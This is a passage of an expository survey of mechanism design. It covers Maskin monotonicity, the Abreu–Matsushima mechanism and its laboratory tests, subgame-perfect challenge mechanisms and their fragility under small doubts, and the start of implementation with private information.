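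Transfers make the group reports match the self-reports. If Alice and Bob's group reports disagree about Alice's preferences, Alice pays a fine. Bob receives the same amount if his report about her matches her self-report, and pays a fine if it does not. The same rule applies to disagreements about Bob. The fine is larger than anything an agent could gain from a change in the outcome. An agent's transfers never depend on their own self-report, so they have no financial reason to lie in it.

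Suppose both consumers are far-sighted, but both write "short-sighted" in their group reports. Alice gains by telling the truth in her self-report, because this challenges Bob's claim and will probably get her nuclear power if the authority draws her as the challenger. But once her self-report is true, Bob can earn money by correcting what he wrote about her in his group report. So the false agreement is not an equilibrium.

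The general proof checks several cases, but the idea is similar. If group reports sometimes differed in an equilibrium, or someone sometimes challenged them, the lotteries would make self-reports truthful and the fines would make group reports match the self-reports. The group reports would then all be true, so they could not differ. Nobody could challenge them either, because when a claim is true, a test allocation is never better for the challenger than the wanted outcome. This is a contradiction, so in every equilibrium the group reports agree and nobody challenges them. They cannot agree on a state with the wrong outcome, because monotonicity would then give someone a profitable challenge.

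Nobody pays anything in equilibrium, and there is a pure-strategy equilibrium in which everyone reports truthfully. If the agents' information about the state is only nearly complete, every equilibrium outcome is still close to the wanted one. The threatened fines may be large, but if there are three or more agents and the test allocations need no money, the designer can make the fines as small as desired with a technique from Abreu and Matsushima.

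The extra reports and lotteries deal with mixed equilibria. Chen and colleagues show that if there are at least three agents and none of them randomises, the designer could simply ask everyone for the state, fine people for disagreeing and reward a justified lone dissenter with a test allocation. This works because agents outside the majority would rather join it. But this simpler mechanism, like the modulo game, has unwanted mixed equilibria.

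A designer who cannot use transfers may have to accept a weaker guarantee. *Compellingness in Nash Implementation* gives conditions under which a finite mechanism without transfers ensures that any remaining unwanted equilibrium is mixed and worse for every agent than the wanted outcome. Agents would have a common interest in avoiding these equilibria, but they may still play one if each expects the others to, just as voters may abandon a popular candidate because they expect everyone else to.

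### Agents who predict one another wrongly

Nash equilibrium requires agents to predict one another's actions correctly, or at least the probabilities of those actions. A designer may prefer to assume only that agents play rationalizable strategies. That is, each agent chooses a best reply to some belief about the others, believes that the others do the same, and so on. In the modulo game, every number is rationalizable, because each one wins against some combination of the others' numbers.

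A mechanism achieves rationalizable implementation if, in every state, every combination of rationalizable messages gives the desired outcome. This covers mixed equilibria, since agents use only rationalizable messages in them. It also covers cases where the agents' beliefs are incompatible.

This stricter standard excludes few additional goals. Bergemann, Morris and Tercieux showed in 2011 that a social choice function must satisfy a strict form of Maskin monotonicity to meet it. The agent whose preferences reverse must strictly prefer the wanted outcome in the original state, whereas Maskin's condition allows indifference. The two conditions are equivalent if agents are never indifferent. They also proved that the strict condition is sufficient if the function never gives any agent their worst outcome and selects a different outcome in each state, which is impossible when there are more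 states than outcomes.

Xiong's *Rationalizable Implementation of Social Choice Functions* finds the exact condition without these two restrictions, for three or more agents. An agent who gets their worst outcome when the designer succeeds has nothing to lose by sending a different message, so the mechanism has to ignore that agent in that state. But the designer does not know the state, and must use the reports to work out both the state and whom to ignore. In one of Xiong's examples, three of four agents get their favourite outcome in each state and the other, a different agent each time, gets their worst. If agents 1, 2 and 3 report the first state, the mechanism ignores agent 4.

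Xiong's condition, strict event monotonicity, includes a round-by-round elimination of messages that are never a best reply. When nobody gets their worst outcome, the order of elimination does not matter and the condition reduces to a form of strict Maskin monotonicity. This explains why the requirements for Nash and rationalizable implementation looked so similar. But Xiong allows mechanisms with infinitely many messages, so the result does not guarantee a finite one.

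## The Abreu–Matsushima mechanism

Abreu and Matsushima (1992), in *Virtual Implementation in Iteratively Undominated Strategies*, found a finite mechanism that needs neither an integer game nor Maskin monotonicity. Iterated dominance leaves only one equilibrium, even when agents can randomise, so they don't have to guess which equilibrium the others will play. In return, the designer has to accept a small probability of a wrong outcome.

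A social choice function is virtually implementable if, for every ε > 0, the designer can exactly implement some function within ε of it in every state. For instance, an authority that wants oil might get oil with probability 99 per cent and another fuel otherwise. Sen and Abreu (1991), in *Virtual Implementation in Nash Equilibrium*, had already applied this definition to Nash equilibrium. Abreu and Matsushima proved that with three or more agents, complete information and finitely many states, a finite mechanism can virtually implement every social choice function by iterated strict dominance. They make only weak assumptions about preferences, roughly that no agent is indifferent among all outcomes and that two types of the same agent rank some lotteries differently. Jain and Lombardi (2018), in *Virtual Implementation in Nash Equilibrium*, modified the mechanism to cover social choice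 rules that allow several outcomes in a state, for societies of more than three agents.

### Why a small error helps so much

In the variant of the energy example that fails Maskin's test, Alice ranks gas first and oil second in both states. When she becomes far-sighted, she only swaps coal and nuclear power at the bottom of her ranking, and nobody else's ranking changes. The authority wants oil in the short-sighted state and nuclear power in the far-sighted one, but no mechanism without lotteries can deliver this.

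Suppose that in the short-sighted state the authority aims for a lottery that gives oil a probability of 98 per cent, and coal and nuclear power 1 per cent each. A far-sighted Alice would exchange the 1 per cent of coal for another 1 per cent of nuclear power, while a short-sighted Alice would refuse, which provides the preference reversal that was missing. When every outcome has a small positive probability, any change in an agent's preferences over lotteries produces a reversal of this kind, so monotonicity is no longer an obstacle.

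### The three parts of the mechanism

Bob ranks the fuels nuclear, oil, coal, gas, and Carol ranks them coal, oil, gas, nuclear. All three consumers know whether Alice is short-sighted. They submit their messages at the same time.

Alice first reports whether she is short-sighted or far-sighted. With probability ε, the authority ignores everything else and chooses coal if she reported being short-sighted and nuclear power if she reported being far-sighted. Bob and Carol have nothing to reveal about themselves, so they need no such lottery. In general, every agent reports on themselves and has a lottery based on that report. These are the "dictator lotteries" that Chen and colleagues later borrowed.

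Each consumer then reports the state K times. With the remaining probability 1 − ε, the authority draws a number between 1 and K. If it draws 37, it looks at everyone's 37th report and chooses the fuel it wants in the state that at least two of the three consumers named. Each report thus controls 1/K of the outcome. With more agents and more states, the designer imposes some fixed outcome unless all the agents, or all but one, name the same state.

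The last part is a fine. The authority finds the earliest report in which anyone contradicts the self-reports, and fines everyone who did so in that report. It also imposes a much smaller fine on anyone who disagrees with all the others when those others agree among themselves. This second fine only breaks ties, and we can make it too small to affect the arithmetic.

### The rounds of elimination

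Suppose Alice is far-sighted. The authority wants nuclear power, but Alice and Carol both prefer oil, and they would almost certainly get it if they both wrote "short-sighted" in all K reports. Suppose also that the choice of fuel is worth at most 100 to anyone, the fine is 1, and K is 101.

Alice's self-report comes first. If she falsely called herself short-sighted, she could make her later lies match that report and might avoid the fine of 1. But she would also get coal instead of nuclear power whenever the authority runs her lottery. If she values that difference at 20 and ε is 6 per cent, she loses 1.2 on average by lying and saves at most 1. She therefore does better to report truthfully about herself, whatever the others do and whatever she writes elsewhere.

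Once everyone can count on a true self-report, Carol is better off telling the truth in her first report of the state, whatever Alice and Bob say in theirs. If Alice or Bob lies in that report and Carol lies too, she is among the first to depart from the self-report and pays 1. Telling the truth would avoid this fine, because somebody else would then have departed before her. It could lose her the fuel she prefers in only one report out of 101, which is worth at most 100/101. If Alice and Bob both tell the truth, Carol's lie doesn't affect the fuel, and she pays the small fine for disagreeing with them. The same reasoning applies to Alice and Bob.

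Since nobody lies in the first report, the earliest possible lie is in the second. The same comparison rules out a lie there, then in the third report, and so on to the 101st. All the reports are therefore true, the authority gets nuclear power, and nobody pays a fine.

The fine works because each consumer wants to start lying just after the others do. If Carol expects Alice to lie from the 40th report onwards, Carol's best reply is to tell the truth through the 40th and lie from the 41st. If Alice were sure of this, she would rather wait until the 42nd. But if they kept adjusting to each other, they would only move towards the end of the list. The reasoning has to start instead from the certainty that nobody will lie in the first report.

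### How the fine, the error and the number of reports depend on one another

Let V be the most that anyone could gain from a change in the outcome, F the fine, and D the least that an agent loses by misreporting their own preferences when the designer runs their lottery. With n agents, each of whom has a lottery that runs with probability ε/n, the design works if

V/K < F < εD/n.

The fine must be larger than the gain from a lie in one report (the left-hand inequality) and smaller than the loss from a false self-report (the right-hand inequality). The tiny second fine must be smaller than the difference between the first fine and that gain. If the outcome is worth 100 and the first fine is 1, the designer therefore needs more than 100 reports, and the agents must reason through about as many steps.

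Combining the two inequalities gives K > nV/(εD), so a closer approximation also requires a longer chain. Since only Alice has a lottery in the example, n is 1 and K must exceed 5/ε. An error of 5 per cent requires more than 100 reports, and an error of 1 per cent requires more than 500 reports and a fine below 0.2.

In this way, the designer can make the fines as small as she likes. Glazer and Perry (1996), in *Virtual Implementation in Backwards Induction*, explain that she can even punish an agent without money, by slightly reducing the probability of the lottery that the agent's self-report has earned.

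Glazer and Perry call the move from exact to virtual implementation a relatively minor loss. That seems fair when ε is tiny or when the designer makes many small decisions. It is less obvious for a single large decision, because the designer must be willing to carry out the lottery. If Alice is short-sighted and the authority draws her lottery, it must choose coal, although it has just learned that oil is the right fuel and both Alice and Bob would rather have oil. If the consumers expected the authority to back out, Alice's self-report would have no consequences for her, and the first round of elimination would fail.

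### Glazer and Rosenthal's objection

Glazer and Rosenthal (1992), in *A Note on Abreu-Matsushima Mechanisms*, accepted the theorem but doubted that people would behave as it predicts. In their example, two players each choose A or B. Both earn a high payoff if they both choose A, a lower payoff if they both choose B, and nothing if they differ. A designer who wanted both to choose B could split the game into 100 pieces and levy a small fine on the first player to choose A. Iterated dominance then gives the designer's outcome. Glazer and Rosenthal suspected that players "would abandon the logic of iterated dominance in favor of the focal point", and said they would hesitate to give long odds on the mechanism's success.

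The objection is that each player has to believe a lot about the other. To choose the designer's action in the first piece, a player only needs to see that a different choice is dominated. In the second piece, the player must also believe that the other has seen this. By the hundredth piece, the player relies on a chain of about a hundred links of the form "she knows that I know that she knows". Only a tiny amount of money depends on each link, and a player who doubts one of them has reason to switch early.

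In *A response to Glazer and Rosenthal* (1992), published in the same issue, Abreu and Matsushima pointed out that iterative reasoning is accepted in conventional decision theory. They also rejected a comparison with well-known paradoxes about common knowledge of rationality. Those paradoxes arise when players move in turn, because a player may see an opponent do something no rational person would do, and must then decide what to believe about that opponent's later moves. In their mechanism everyone reports at once, so nobody faces this problem. Abreu and Matsushima added that a designer could explain the mechanism to the players in advance, and said their gut instinct was that it would not fare poorly.

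Both sides were guessing about what people would do in a controlled experiment, so Martin Sefton and Abdullah Yavaş ran one.

### The first laboratory tests

Sefton and Yavaş (1996), in *Abreu–Matsushima Mechanisms*, used Glazer and Rosenthal's game. Two players earned 480 points each if both chose red, 240 each if both chose blue, and nothing if they chose different colours. In a preliminary trial without any mechanism, 22 of 24 players chose red. The experimenters then tried to make people choose blue with a mechanism in which each player submitted a sequence of T colours. Each pair of choices counted for 1/T of the payoffs. The player who chose red earlier in the sequence lost 90 points, and both lost 90 if they first chose red at the same position.

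A player gains at most 480/T by choosing red in the first position, so the fine eliminates that choice if T is at least 6. The experimenters ran separate sessions with T equal to 4, 8 and 12. In each, 30 students played 14 paid rounds, facing a new opponent every time. Only all-blue sequences survive iterated dominance when T is 8 or 12. When T is 4, any sequence is an equilibrium if both players choose it.

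The results were nearly the opposite of the prediction. In the sessions with 8 and 12 choices, only about one sequence in thirty was entirely blue over the last seven rounds. With 4 choices, where the theory doesn't uniquely predict blue, 29 of the 30 sequences in the final round were entirely blue.

The individual sequences help to explain this. Nearly all of them started with some blue choices and then switched to red for good, as one would expect from players trying to avoid being the first to choose red. On average they switched after three or four blue choices, and this number did not differ significantly between sessions. Three or four choices make up most or all of a sequence of 4, but at most a third of a sequence of 12. A larger T therefore reduced the share of blue choices, even though in theory it makes the fine more powerful. If people switched after four truthful reports in a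 mechanism with 101 reports, they would tell the truth in only about 4 per cent of them.

Few designers want to push people away from an outcome that is better for all of them. Sefton and Yavaş therefore ran a second experiment with 90 other students, in which both players earned more from blue but red was the safer choice. Earlier experiments had found that people tend to settle on red in such games. Here the mechanism only had to give the players enough confidence to do what was good for them. It was somewhat more successful, though still far from the prediction:

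| Choices per sequence | Is all-blue the only prediction? | All-blue sequences |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | No | 43 per cent over 14 rounds |
| 8 | Yes | 11 of 30 in the first round, none in the last |
| 12 | Yes | 38 per cent over 14 rounds |

Here blue play did increase when the number of choices went from 8 to 12, as Abreu and Matsushima's argument implies. It isn't clear why the session with 8 choices went so badly.

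These experiments tested only the pieces and the fine. There were no self-reports or lotteries, and the colours had no meaning. In the full mechanism the designer wants the agents to tell the truth, which may be focal, so agents could report honestly more often than subjects chose blue. The experimenters also gave no explanation of the kind Abreu and Matsushima had proposed, partly because subjects might have taken it as a hint about what the experimenter wanted. Sefton and Yavaş note that an explanation would help only if each player believed that it had convinced the others. An explanation would be easier to give in the second game, where a designer could truthfully tell the players that the fine would help them to earn the most.

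### Would it be easier to move in turn?

Glazer and Perry proposed a sequential version, which they expected people to find more intuitive. It also suits a designer who cannot keep the reports secret. The agents take turns and see everything that came before. They report the state in K stages and then make their self-reports at the end. The designer fines the last agent, rather than the first, to contradict those self-reports.

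An agent can solve this game by working backwards. At the end, the lotteries make self-reports truthful, as before. In stage K, the last agent to speak knows that lying would make them the last liar, and that the fine for this outweighs anything they could gain by changing 1/K of the outcome. They therefore tell the truth unless they already know that doing so would not reduce what they pay, and the agent before them can foresee this. The same reasoning extends back to the first report, so nobody lies on the unique equilibrium path.

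Katok, Sefton and Yavas (2002), in *Implementation by Iterative Dominance and Backward Induction*, compared the two versions by running five sessions of each, with 174 students in all. Players earned 200 points each for coordinating on one action and 100 each for coordinating on the other, and the designer again wanted the 100-point outcome. There were 10 pieces, and the fine was 50 points, well above the 20 points at stake in each piece. Each student played three practice rounds and 14 paid ones, nearly always against a new opponent.

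| | Simultaneous | Sequential |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted outcome, first paid round | 0 of 43 games | 3 of 44 games |
| Predicted outcome, last round | 30 per cent | 18 per cent |
| Predicted outcome, all paid rounds | 15 per cent | 10 per cent |
| Designer's action, last seven rounds (average of sessions) | 75 per cent | 58 per cent |

Moving in turn did not help. Most of the differences favour the simultaneous version, but only the one in the bottom row is statistically significant, and only at the 10 per cent level.

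The students understood the immediate incentives. They avoided dominated strategies 95 per cent of the time in the simultaneous version, and second movers in the sequential version did so 98 per cent of the time. They failed to follow the argument through to the end, though they got further with practice. In the simultaneous sessions, their sequences at first contained three or four of the designer's actions on average, and by the final round consisted mostly of those actions. Results varied widely between groups. In one simultaneous session no game produced the predicted outcome, while in another 59 per cent of the games in the last seven rounds did.

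Practice with the same partner may help more. Katok and colleagues mention an experiment by Clark and Sefton in which the mechanism did better when the same two people played repeatedly, at least when it was designed to produce the outcome both preferred. After seeing a partner switch at the fourth choice, a player can wait until the fifth in their next game, and the partner can then respond.

### Learning instead of reasoning

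Algorithms that learn by trial and error should eventually reach the same outcome without any chain of reasoning. In regret matching, a simple example, the learner calculates after each round how much more each message would have earned against the others' past messages, then chooses among the better messages in proportion to those gains. In the long run, play approaches the set of correlated equilibria, in which agents may coordinate their choices through shared signals. Iterated strict dominance rules out every correlated equilibrium except the wanted one.

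Learners can be slow to settle on the truth in a mechanism of this kind. Banerjee, Chen and Sun (2025), in *Correlated equilibrium implementation*, simulated a buyer and a seller who used regret matching to play several mechanisms. The learners took about 200 rounds to settle on the truth in a mechanism that the three economists had designed for this purpose, and about 5,000 in one modelled on Abreu and Matsushima's. The slower mechanism was that of Chen and colleagues, with the dictator lotteries always running at a small probability. These lotteries kept producing unwanted payments after the learners had settled.

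That version did not split the outcome into K pieces. Banerjee and colleagues expect the original to be even slower when K is large, because the number of possible messages grows with K. With only two states, an agent can fill in 10 reports in 1,024 ways and 100 reports in about 10³⁰ ways.

### Removing the error and shortening the chain

The lotteries introduce an error because they may run even when everyone agrees. Abreu and Matsushima (1994), in *Exact Implementation*, showed how to remove the error by relying on weak dominance. If the designer runs the lotteries only when reports conflict, a false self-report sometimes leaves the agent no worse off, so the truth dominates it only weakly. The agents must then avoid weakly dominated strategies, even ones that would not hurt them given what they expect the others to do. When the goal is not monotonic, an unwanted Nash equilibrium must remain,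 and the exact version excludes it only because it uses weakly dominated strategies.

The chain of reasoning is the more serious problem in practice. Katok and colleagues cite experiments by Costa-Gomes, Crawford and Broseta in which people usually played the equilibrium when a game took one or two rounds of elimination to solve, but much less often when it took three.

A designer who can impose large fines needs only two rounds. Suppose Alice, Bob and Carol sit in a circle, and each reports their own preferences and those of the neighbour on their left. The authority chooses the fuel based on the reports about neighbours, apart from the small chance that it runs a lottery. Anyone whose report about a neighbour contradicts that neighbour's self-report pays a fine above 100, which is more than the whole outcome is worth to anyone. Since your self-report doesn't affect your own fine, even a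 very small chance of a lottery makes a truthful self-report strictly best. Once all the self-reports are true, the fine for lying about a neighbour exceeds anything the lie could gain. The designer therefore splits the outcome into pieces only to keep the fine small.

Some designs need only two rounds even in harder settings. Arya, Glover and Young (1995), in *Virtual Implementation in Separable Bayesian Environments Using Simple Mechanisms*, achieve this for agents with private information, under certain conditions on how that information affects preferences. Their mechanisms use few messages, and the number does not grow as the approximation gets closer. Private information brings back restrictions on what a designer can achieve. As Kunimoto and Serrano (2010) recount, the goal must then be incentive compatible and satisfy a further condition called measurability. Matsushima later published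 a two-round design for large economies, and other two-round designs rely on agents who slightly prefer to be honest.

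## Sequential mechanisms and their sensitivity to small doubts

Mechanisms in which the agents move in stages can get around Maskin monotonicity without the small error of virtual implementation, because they rely on subgame-perfect equilibrium, a stricter prediction than Nash equilibrium. A strategy in such a mechanism is a complete plan that also covers situations nobody expects to arise, so a Nash equilibrium can depend on a threat that an agent would never carry out, as long as nobody tests it. Subgame perfection rules out such threats by requiring the plans to form an equilibrium from every later point in the game as well, including points that play would not normally reach.

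### Announce, challenge and test

In the simplest mechanism of Moore and Repullo, one agent announces the state and a second agent accepts or challenges the announcement. After a challenge, the first agent chooses between two outcomes, x and y. The designer picks them so that the first agent prefers x if the announcement was true and y if it was false. The second agent must do better under y, and worse under x, than by accepting the announcement, so that only a false announcement is worth challenging.

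A one-stage mechanism can break up a false agreement only if somebody's ranking of the agreed outcome has changed. A sequential mechanism can include a test that exploits a change in the ranking of any two outcomes. Suppose a town wants to charge each household more for a bridge the more that household values it. If one household's valuation rises from 1 to 100, nobody ranks the bridge with the old bills lower than before, so monotonicity rules out raising that household's bill. A sequential mechanism can still raise the bill, because the household will now make different choices in a suitable test.

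Aghion, Fudenberg and colleagues (2012), in *Subgame-Perfect Implementation Under Information Perturbations*, work through a contract first described by Oliver Hart and John Moore. A seller supplies one item, which is worth 14 if its quality is high and 10 if it is low. Both parties see the quality but a court cannot, and they want the buyer to pay exactly what the item is worth. This goal is not monotonic, because "the item for 10" only becomes more attractive to the buyer when the quality is high. The contract has three stages:

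1. The buyer announces "high" or "low". If he announces "high", he pays 14 and the game ends.
2. If he announces "low", the seller either accepts a price of 10 or challenges him.
3. If she challenges, he pays a fine of 9 to a third party and may then buy the item for 6. If he buys, the third party passes the fine on to the seller. If he refuses, the seller also pays the third party 9, and a coin toss decides who gets the item.

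The table gives the buyer's payoff followed by the seller's, counting a half-chance of the item as half its value.

| | High quality | Low quality |
|---|---|---|
| "High" | 0, 14 | −4, 14 |
| "Low", accepted | 4, 10 | 0, 10 |
| "Low", challenged, buyer buys | −1, 15 | −5, 15 |
| "Low", challenged, buyer refuses | −2, −2 | −4, −4 |

We solve the game backwards. A challenged buyer buys if the quality is high (−1 is better than −2) and refuses if it is low (−4 is better than −5). The seller therefore gains from challenging a false "low" and loses from challenging a true one. A buyer with a high-quality item gets 0 by telling the truth and −1 by lying, so he tells the truth, and nobody pays a fine.

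The contract has another Nash equilibrium, in which the buyer always announces "low" and plans to refuse the offer of 6, and the seller never challenges. Subgame perfection excludes it because a buyer with a high-quality item would accept the offer if it were made.

When agents can make payments and fines can be large enough, Moore and Repullo's mechanism can implement any social choice function by testing the agents one after another. Each agent's preferences need to be known to only one other agent. Their mechanism for more general settings uses simultaneous moves and integer games, and they presented it to show "what is possible, not what is realistic".

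Payments also solve King Solomon's problem. Suppose the child is worth 100 to its mother and 40 to an impostor, and Solomon knows that 70 lies between the two values. He first asks Anna whether the child is hers. If she says no, Bess gets it. If she says yes, Bess can let Anna have the child or take it herself for 70, in which case Anna pays a fine of 5. Bess will pay 70 only if she is the mother. Anna foresees this, so she claims the child only if it is hers, and no money changes hands. Money also makes Solomon's goal Maskin monotonic, since a mother would rather pay 70 than lose the child and an impostor would not.

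### A small chance of a wrong signal

So far the buyer and seller have been certain of the quality. Suppose now that each sees only a signal of it, and that high and low quality are equally likely. The seller's signal is wrong about 1 per cent of the time and the buyer's far less often. In one case that Aghion and colleagues study, these error rates make the seller's signal about 200 times more likely than the buyer's to be the wrong one when the two conflict.

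Suppose the seller expects the buyer to tell the truth, and she has a high signal but he announces "low". She concludes that her own signal was wrong and accepts the price of 10, because challenging a truthful buyer would cost her 14. But a buyer who foresees this will announce "low" whatever his signal. The original argument fails here because it required that nothing the buyer said could make the seller doubt what she had seen.

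The resulting damage may be small. With these numbers, there is an equilibrium in which a buyer with a high signal lies about 3 per cent of the time, and a seller with a high signal who hears "low" challenges about 80 per cent of the time. She then thinks there is a 14 in 19 chance that he is lying, so a challenge is worth 10 to her on average, the same as accepting. He gains 4 from a lie she accepts and loses 1 from a lie she challenges, so lying gains him nothing on average. As the errors become rarer, so do the lies. Aghion and colleagues acknowledge that their results on truth-telling do not rule out mixed equilibria whose outcomes approach the intended one.

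More troublingly, they find that small doubts can also bring back the equilibrium that subgame perfection had excluded. Suppose signals conflict 1 per cent of the time when the quality is low and far less often when it is high. Conflicting signals then mean that the quality is almost certainly low. The buyer again announces "low" whatever his signal, and the seller never challenges.

This is an equilibrium because the seller has no reason to challenge. If she unexpectedly challenges a buyer who has a high signal, he may conclude that hers is low. Conflicting signals would mean that the item is probably worth 10, so he should refuse the offer, and she expects him to. The buyer therefore pays 10 for an item that both may be almost sure is worth 14. The equilibrium survives however small the chance of an error becomes.

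It is odd for the buyer to take a challenge as a sign that the seller's signal is low, because a seller with a low signal has the most to lose from challenging. But nobody challenges in equilibrium, so he cannot work out from her plan what a challenge means. Aghion and colleagues use a standard definition, sequential equilibrium, which allows any belief that could arise if agents occasionally made mistakes, and a seller with a low signal may be more likely to challenge by mistake. When the buyer was certain of the quality, no such belief could have changed his mind about it.

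### Why every stage mechanism has this weakness

Aghion and colleagues prove a general version of this result. If a finite stage mechanism implements a goal in subgame-perfect equilibrium and the goal is not Maskin monotonic, there are arbitrarily small doubts under which the mechanism has a sequential equilibrium with an unwanted outcome.

The proof starts with a goal that is not monotonic. For such a goal, the plans that give a wanted outcome in some state θ are also a Nash equilibrium in another state θ′, where that outcome is unwanted. Subgame perfection rules them out in θ′ only because some agent's plan contains an empty threat. Aghion and colleagues then choose the errors in the signals so that an agent facing an unexpected move can believe the state is θ after all, which makes the threat worth carrying out.

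Monotonic goals are much less fragile. Under a slightly stronger form of monotonicity, a designer can often use a one-stage mechanism whose equilibria change only slightly when the agents have small doubts. Kim-Sau Chung and Jeffrey Ely had already shown in 2003 that non-monotonic goals are also fragile when the designer relies on agents to avoid weakly dominated strategies.

The theorem mattered to a debate about why firms own assets. Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart had argued that ownership protects people who invest in a business relationship when contracts cannot depend on facts that are unverifiable in court. Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole replied that a three-stage mechanism would let contracts depend on such facts. If small doubts can upset the mechanism, ownership may still be useful. Aghion and colleagues give an example in which a seller can invest in quality but only the buyer later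 learns the result. A contract can bring about nearly efficient investment if the item's owner can fall back on an outside use for it, but not otherwise.

How much the theorem matters to a designer depends on which doubts are realistic. *Robustness of subgame perfect implementation* (2016), a Bank of England working paper, argues that people usually know their own preferences better than anyone else does, and considers only doubts consistent with this. In the contract, a buyer who is sure that the item is worth 14 to him will buy it for 6 whatever he thinks the seller saw. His threat to refuse is then empty again, and the equilibrium in which he always lies disappears. The assumption is reasonable if the item's value depends on the buyer's tastes, but less so if both parties are judging the condition of a machine.

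### Renegotiation and the third party

The contract also fails if the parties can cancel the fines. Suppose the quality is high and the buyer has lied, been challenged and refused the offer. If they follow the contract, each ends up with −2. If they agree to trade without fines, they have 14 to share, and an equal split of the gain gives each 7. A buyer who expects this deal will refuse the offer of 6, because accepting it would leave him with −1. The seller would then get 7 by challenging and 10 by accepting his lie, so she accepts it, and the buyer lies.

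A third party entitled to the fines can block this deal, but also has an incentive to cause disputes. If the buyer truthfully announces "low", a false challenge costs the seller 14 and brings the third party 18. The third party could secretly pay the seller 16 to make one, and both would gain at the buyer's expense. Moore and Repullo note that with three or more agents, the fines could go to an agent outside the dispute, so no money leaves the group. That agent would have the same incentive to cause disputes.

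### Why people do not challenge lies

Challenge mechanisms have had trouble in the laboratory even without these complications. Aghion and colleagues also tested a small amount of uncertainty in the experiment where pessimistic buyers lied about goods whose value they knew. An earlier draft, *Subgame Perfect Implementation under Perfect and Almost Perfect Information*, reports that lies became significantly more common even when the uncertainty was only 1 per cent. Sellers also began to challenge truthful low announcements, because they thought the buyer might accept the offer.

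Fehr, Powell and Wilkening (2021), in *Behavioral Constraints on the Design of Subgame-Perfect Implementation Mechanisms*, found that sequential mechanisms can also fail because buyers retaliate against sellers who challenge them, even when the buyers have lied. In the experiment, the seller first chose how much effort to make, which affected the item's value to the buyer. The buyer then announced a value between 100 and 300. The price was 70 plus three quarters of the amount by which the announcement exceeded 100. If the seller challenged the announcement, the buyer paid a fine of 250 and could then buy the item for 5 more than the announced value. If he refused, there was no trade and the seller also paid 250.

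Fehr, Powell and Wilkening's *Online Appendix* analyses the case of an item worth 260. The table shows what happens if the buyer tells the truth or announces 240.

| | Buyer's payoff | Seller's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Truth | 70 | 190 |
| Lie, accepted | 85 | 175 |
| Lie, challenged, buyer buys | −235 | 495 |
| Lie, challenged, buyer refuses | −250 | −250 |

A challenged buyer who cares only about money should buy, since refusing costs him another 15. But refusing also costs the seller 745, so the buyer pays only about two cents for each dollar she loses. Challenged buyers refused with very high probability. A challenge is worthwhile for the seller only if the buyer accepts at least 57 per cent of the time. Buyers regularly told small lies, and sellers challenged only about 20 per cent of them.

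Small lies are the safest because they make retaliation cheapest. If the buyer had announced 160 instead, he would have had to give up 95 to cost the seller 665, or about 14 cents for each dollar the seller lost.

Fehr and colleagues explain this behaviour by assuming that people who feel aggrieved will pay to reduce the other party's earnings. How aggrieved they feel depends on how far they expect to fall short of what the contract would have given them if everyone had told the truth. A fined buyer feels aggrieved even if the fine was his own fault. Fehr and colleagues prove that every challenge mechanism of this type fails for some combinations of vindictive buyers and sellers, unless the price is the same for all values. In an earlier version of the study, *Handing Out Guns at a Knife Fight* (2014), most subjects opted out of the mechanism when they could.

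### Asking both sides at once

Fehr and colleagues redesigned the mechanism so that the seller's desire to retaliate would encourage truth-telling. The buyer and seller both announce the value at the same time. If they disagree, the seller pays her fine immediately and then decides whether to challenge. A buyer's lie now costs her money, which makes her angry, and she has less to lose from a challenge because she has already paid the fine. With the original fines, a seller who was sure that the buyer would refuse would challenge a false report of 240 only if she was willing to give up at least $1.27 to make him lose a dollar. In the new mechanism, she would challenge if she was willing to give up about 52 cents. Rates of truth-telling were high under the new design.

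A smaller fine for the seller can also introduce an unwanted equilibrium. In an example from Fehr and colleagues, a vindictive buyer and seller may both report 240 for an item worth 260. If the seller told the truth, she would pay the fine and challenge the buyer, and he would refuse the offer. In the original mechanism, the same two people would always tell the truth.

Chen, Holden and colleagues (2023), in *Getting dynamic implementation to work*, also rely on simultaneous reports. Their two-stage mechanism can implement any social choice function under complete information. They assume that agents are rational and confident of one another's rationality when the game begins, but make no assumption about what agents conclude from a surprising move.

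A variation on the contract with values 14 and 10 shows how simultaneous reports can help. Both parties report the quality and trade at the corresponding price if they agree. If they disagree, the buyer pays 9 and chooses between buying for 6 and the coin toss. The seller receives 9 if his choice supports her report and pays 9 if it does not. A seller with a high signal now reports before hearing the buyer's announcement, so it cannot make her doubt her signal. If he lies, she gets 15 by reporting "high" and 10 by also reporting "low". She therefore reports "high", and the buyer loses money by lying. Truth-telling remains an equilibrium when there is a 1 per cent chance that the seller is wrong.

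In experiments, Chen and colleagues' mechanism was good at getting subjects to tell the truth, both with and without uncertainty about the state. It produced more truthful reports and more efficient outcomes than several earlier mechanisms, and subjects were willing to use it when they had the choice. It also led to efficient investment when both parties had to invest before trading.

Chen and colleagues prove that their mechanism withstands small amounts of uncertainty. Their result cannot cover every kind of small doubt if the mechanism is finite and the goal is not monotonic, because the 2012 theorem still applies. In the variation above, for example, both parties might always report "low" because the buyer would take an unexpected "high" as a mistake by a seller with a low signal.

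## Implementation when agents have private information

The mechanisms so far require all agents to know the state, or very nearly know it, because one agent has to expose another's lie. Bidders at an auction cannot do this, since each knows only their own type. Economists usually assume that the agents share a prior, which gives the probability of every combination of types, and that each agent updates it after learning their own type. A combination of strategies is a Bayesian Nash equilibrium if no agent of any type can raise their expected payoff by changing their message while the others keep their strategies.

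Private information makes even partial implementation harder. The designer can no longer rely on the other agents' reports to override one agent's lie, so the goal has to be incentive compatible, meaning that truthful reporting is an equilibrium when agents are asked for their types. Bad equilibria can remain even when the goal meets this condition.

### A message that exposes a lie

*Mechanism Design with Incomplete Information* (Palfrey and Srivastava, 1989) gives a small example, which we can retell as a story about a desk by the window. Gus wants the desk. Fay is equally likely to want it too or not to care, and only she knows which. Their manager wants Fay to have the desk if she wants it and Gus to have it otherwise.

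If the manager simply asks Fay, telling the truth is an equilibrium. Always claiming to want the desk is another, because the lie costs Fay nothing when she doesn't care. Gus then never gets the desk. He has no say in this mechanism, so the manager gives him a choice between accepting Fay's report and reversing it:

| | Gus accepts | Gus reverses |
|---|---|---|
| Fay: "I want it" | Fay gets the desk | Gus gets the desk |
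| Fay: "I don't care" | Gus gets the desk | Fay gets the desk |

If Fay always says "I want it", Gus reverses her report and gets the desk. Fay would then say "I don't care" when she wants the desk, so the bad equilibrium no longer exists. If Fay is truthful, Gus gets the desk half the time whether or not he reverses her report, so he is willing to accept it. In the only other equilibrium without randomising, Fay always lies and Gus always reverses, which gives the right outcome. Some bad mixed equilibria remain. For instance, if both toss a coin to choose their messages, neither can gain by changing strategy.

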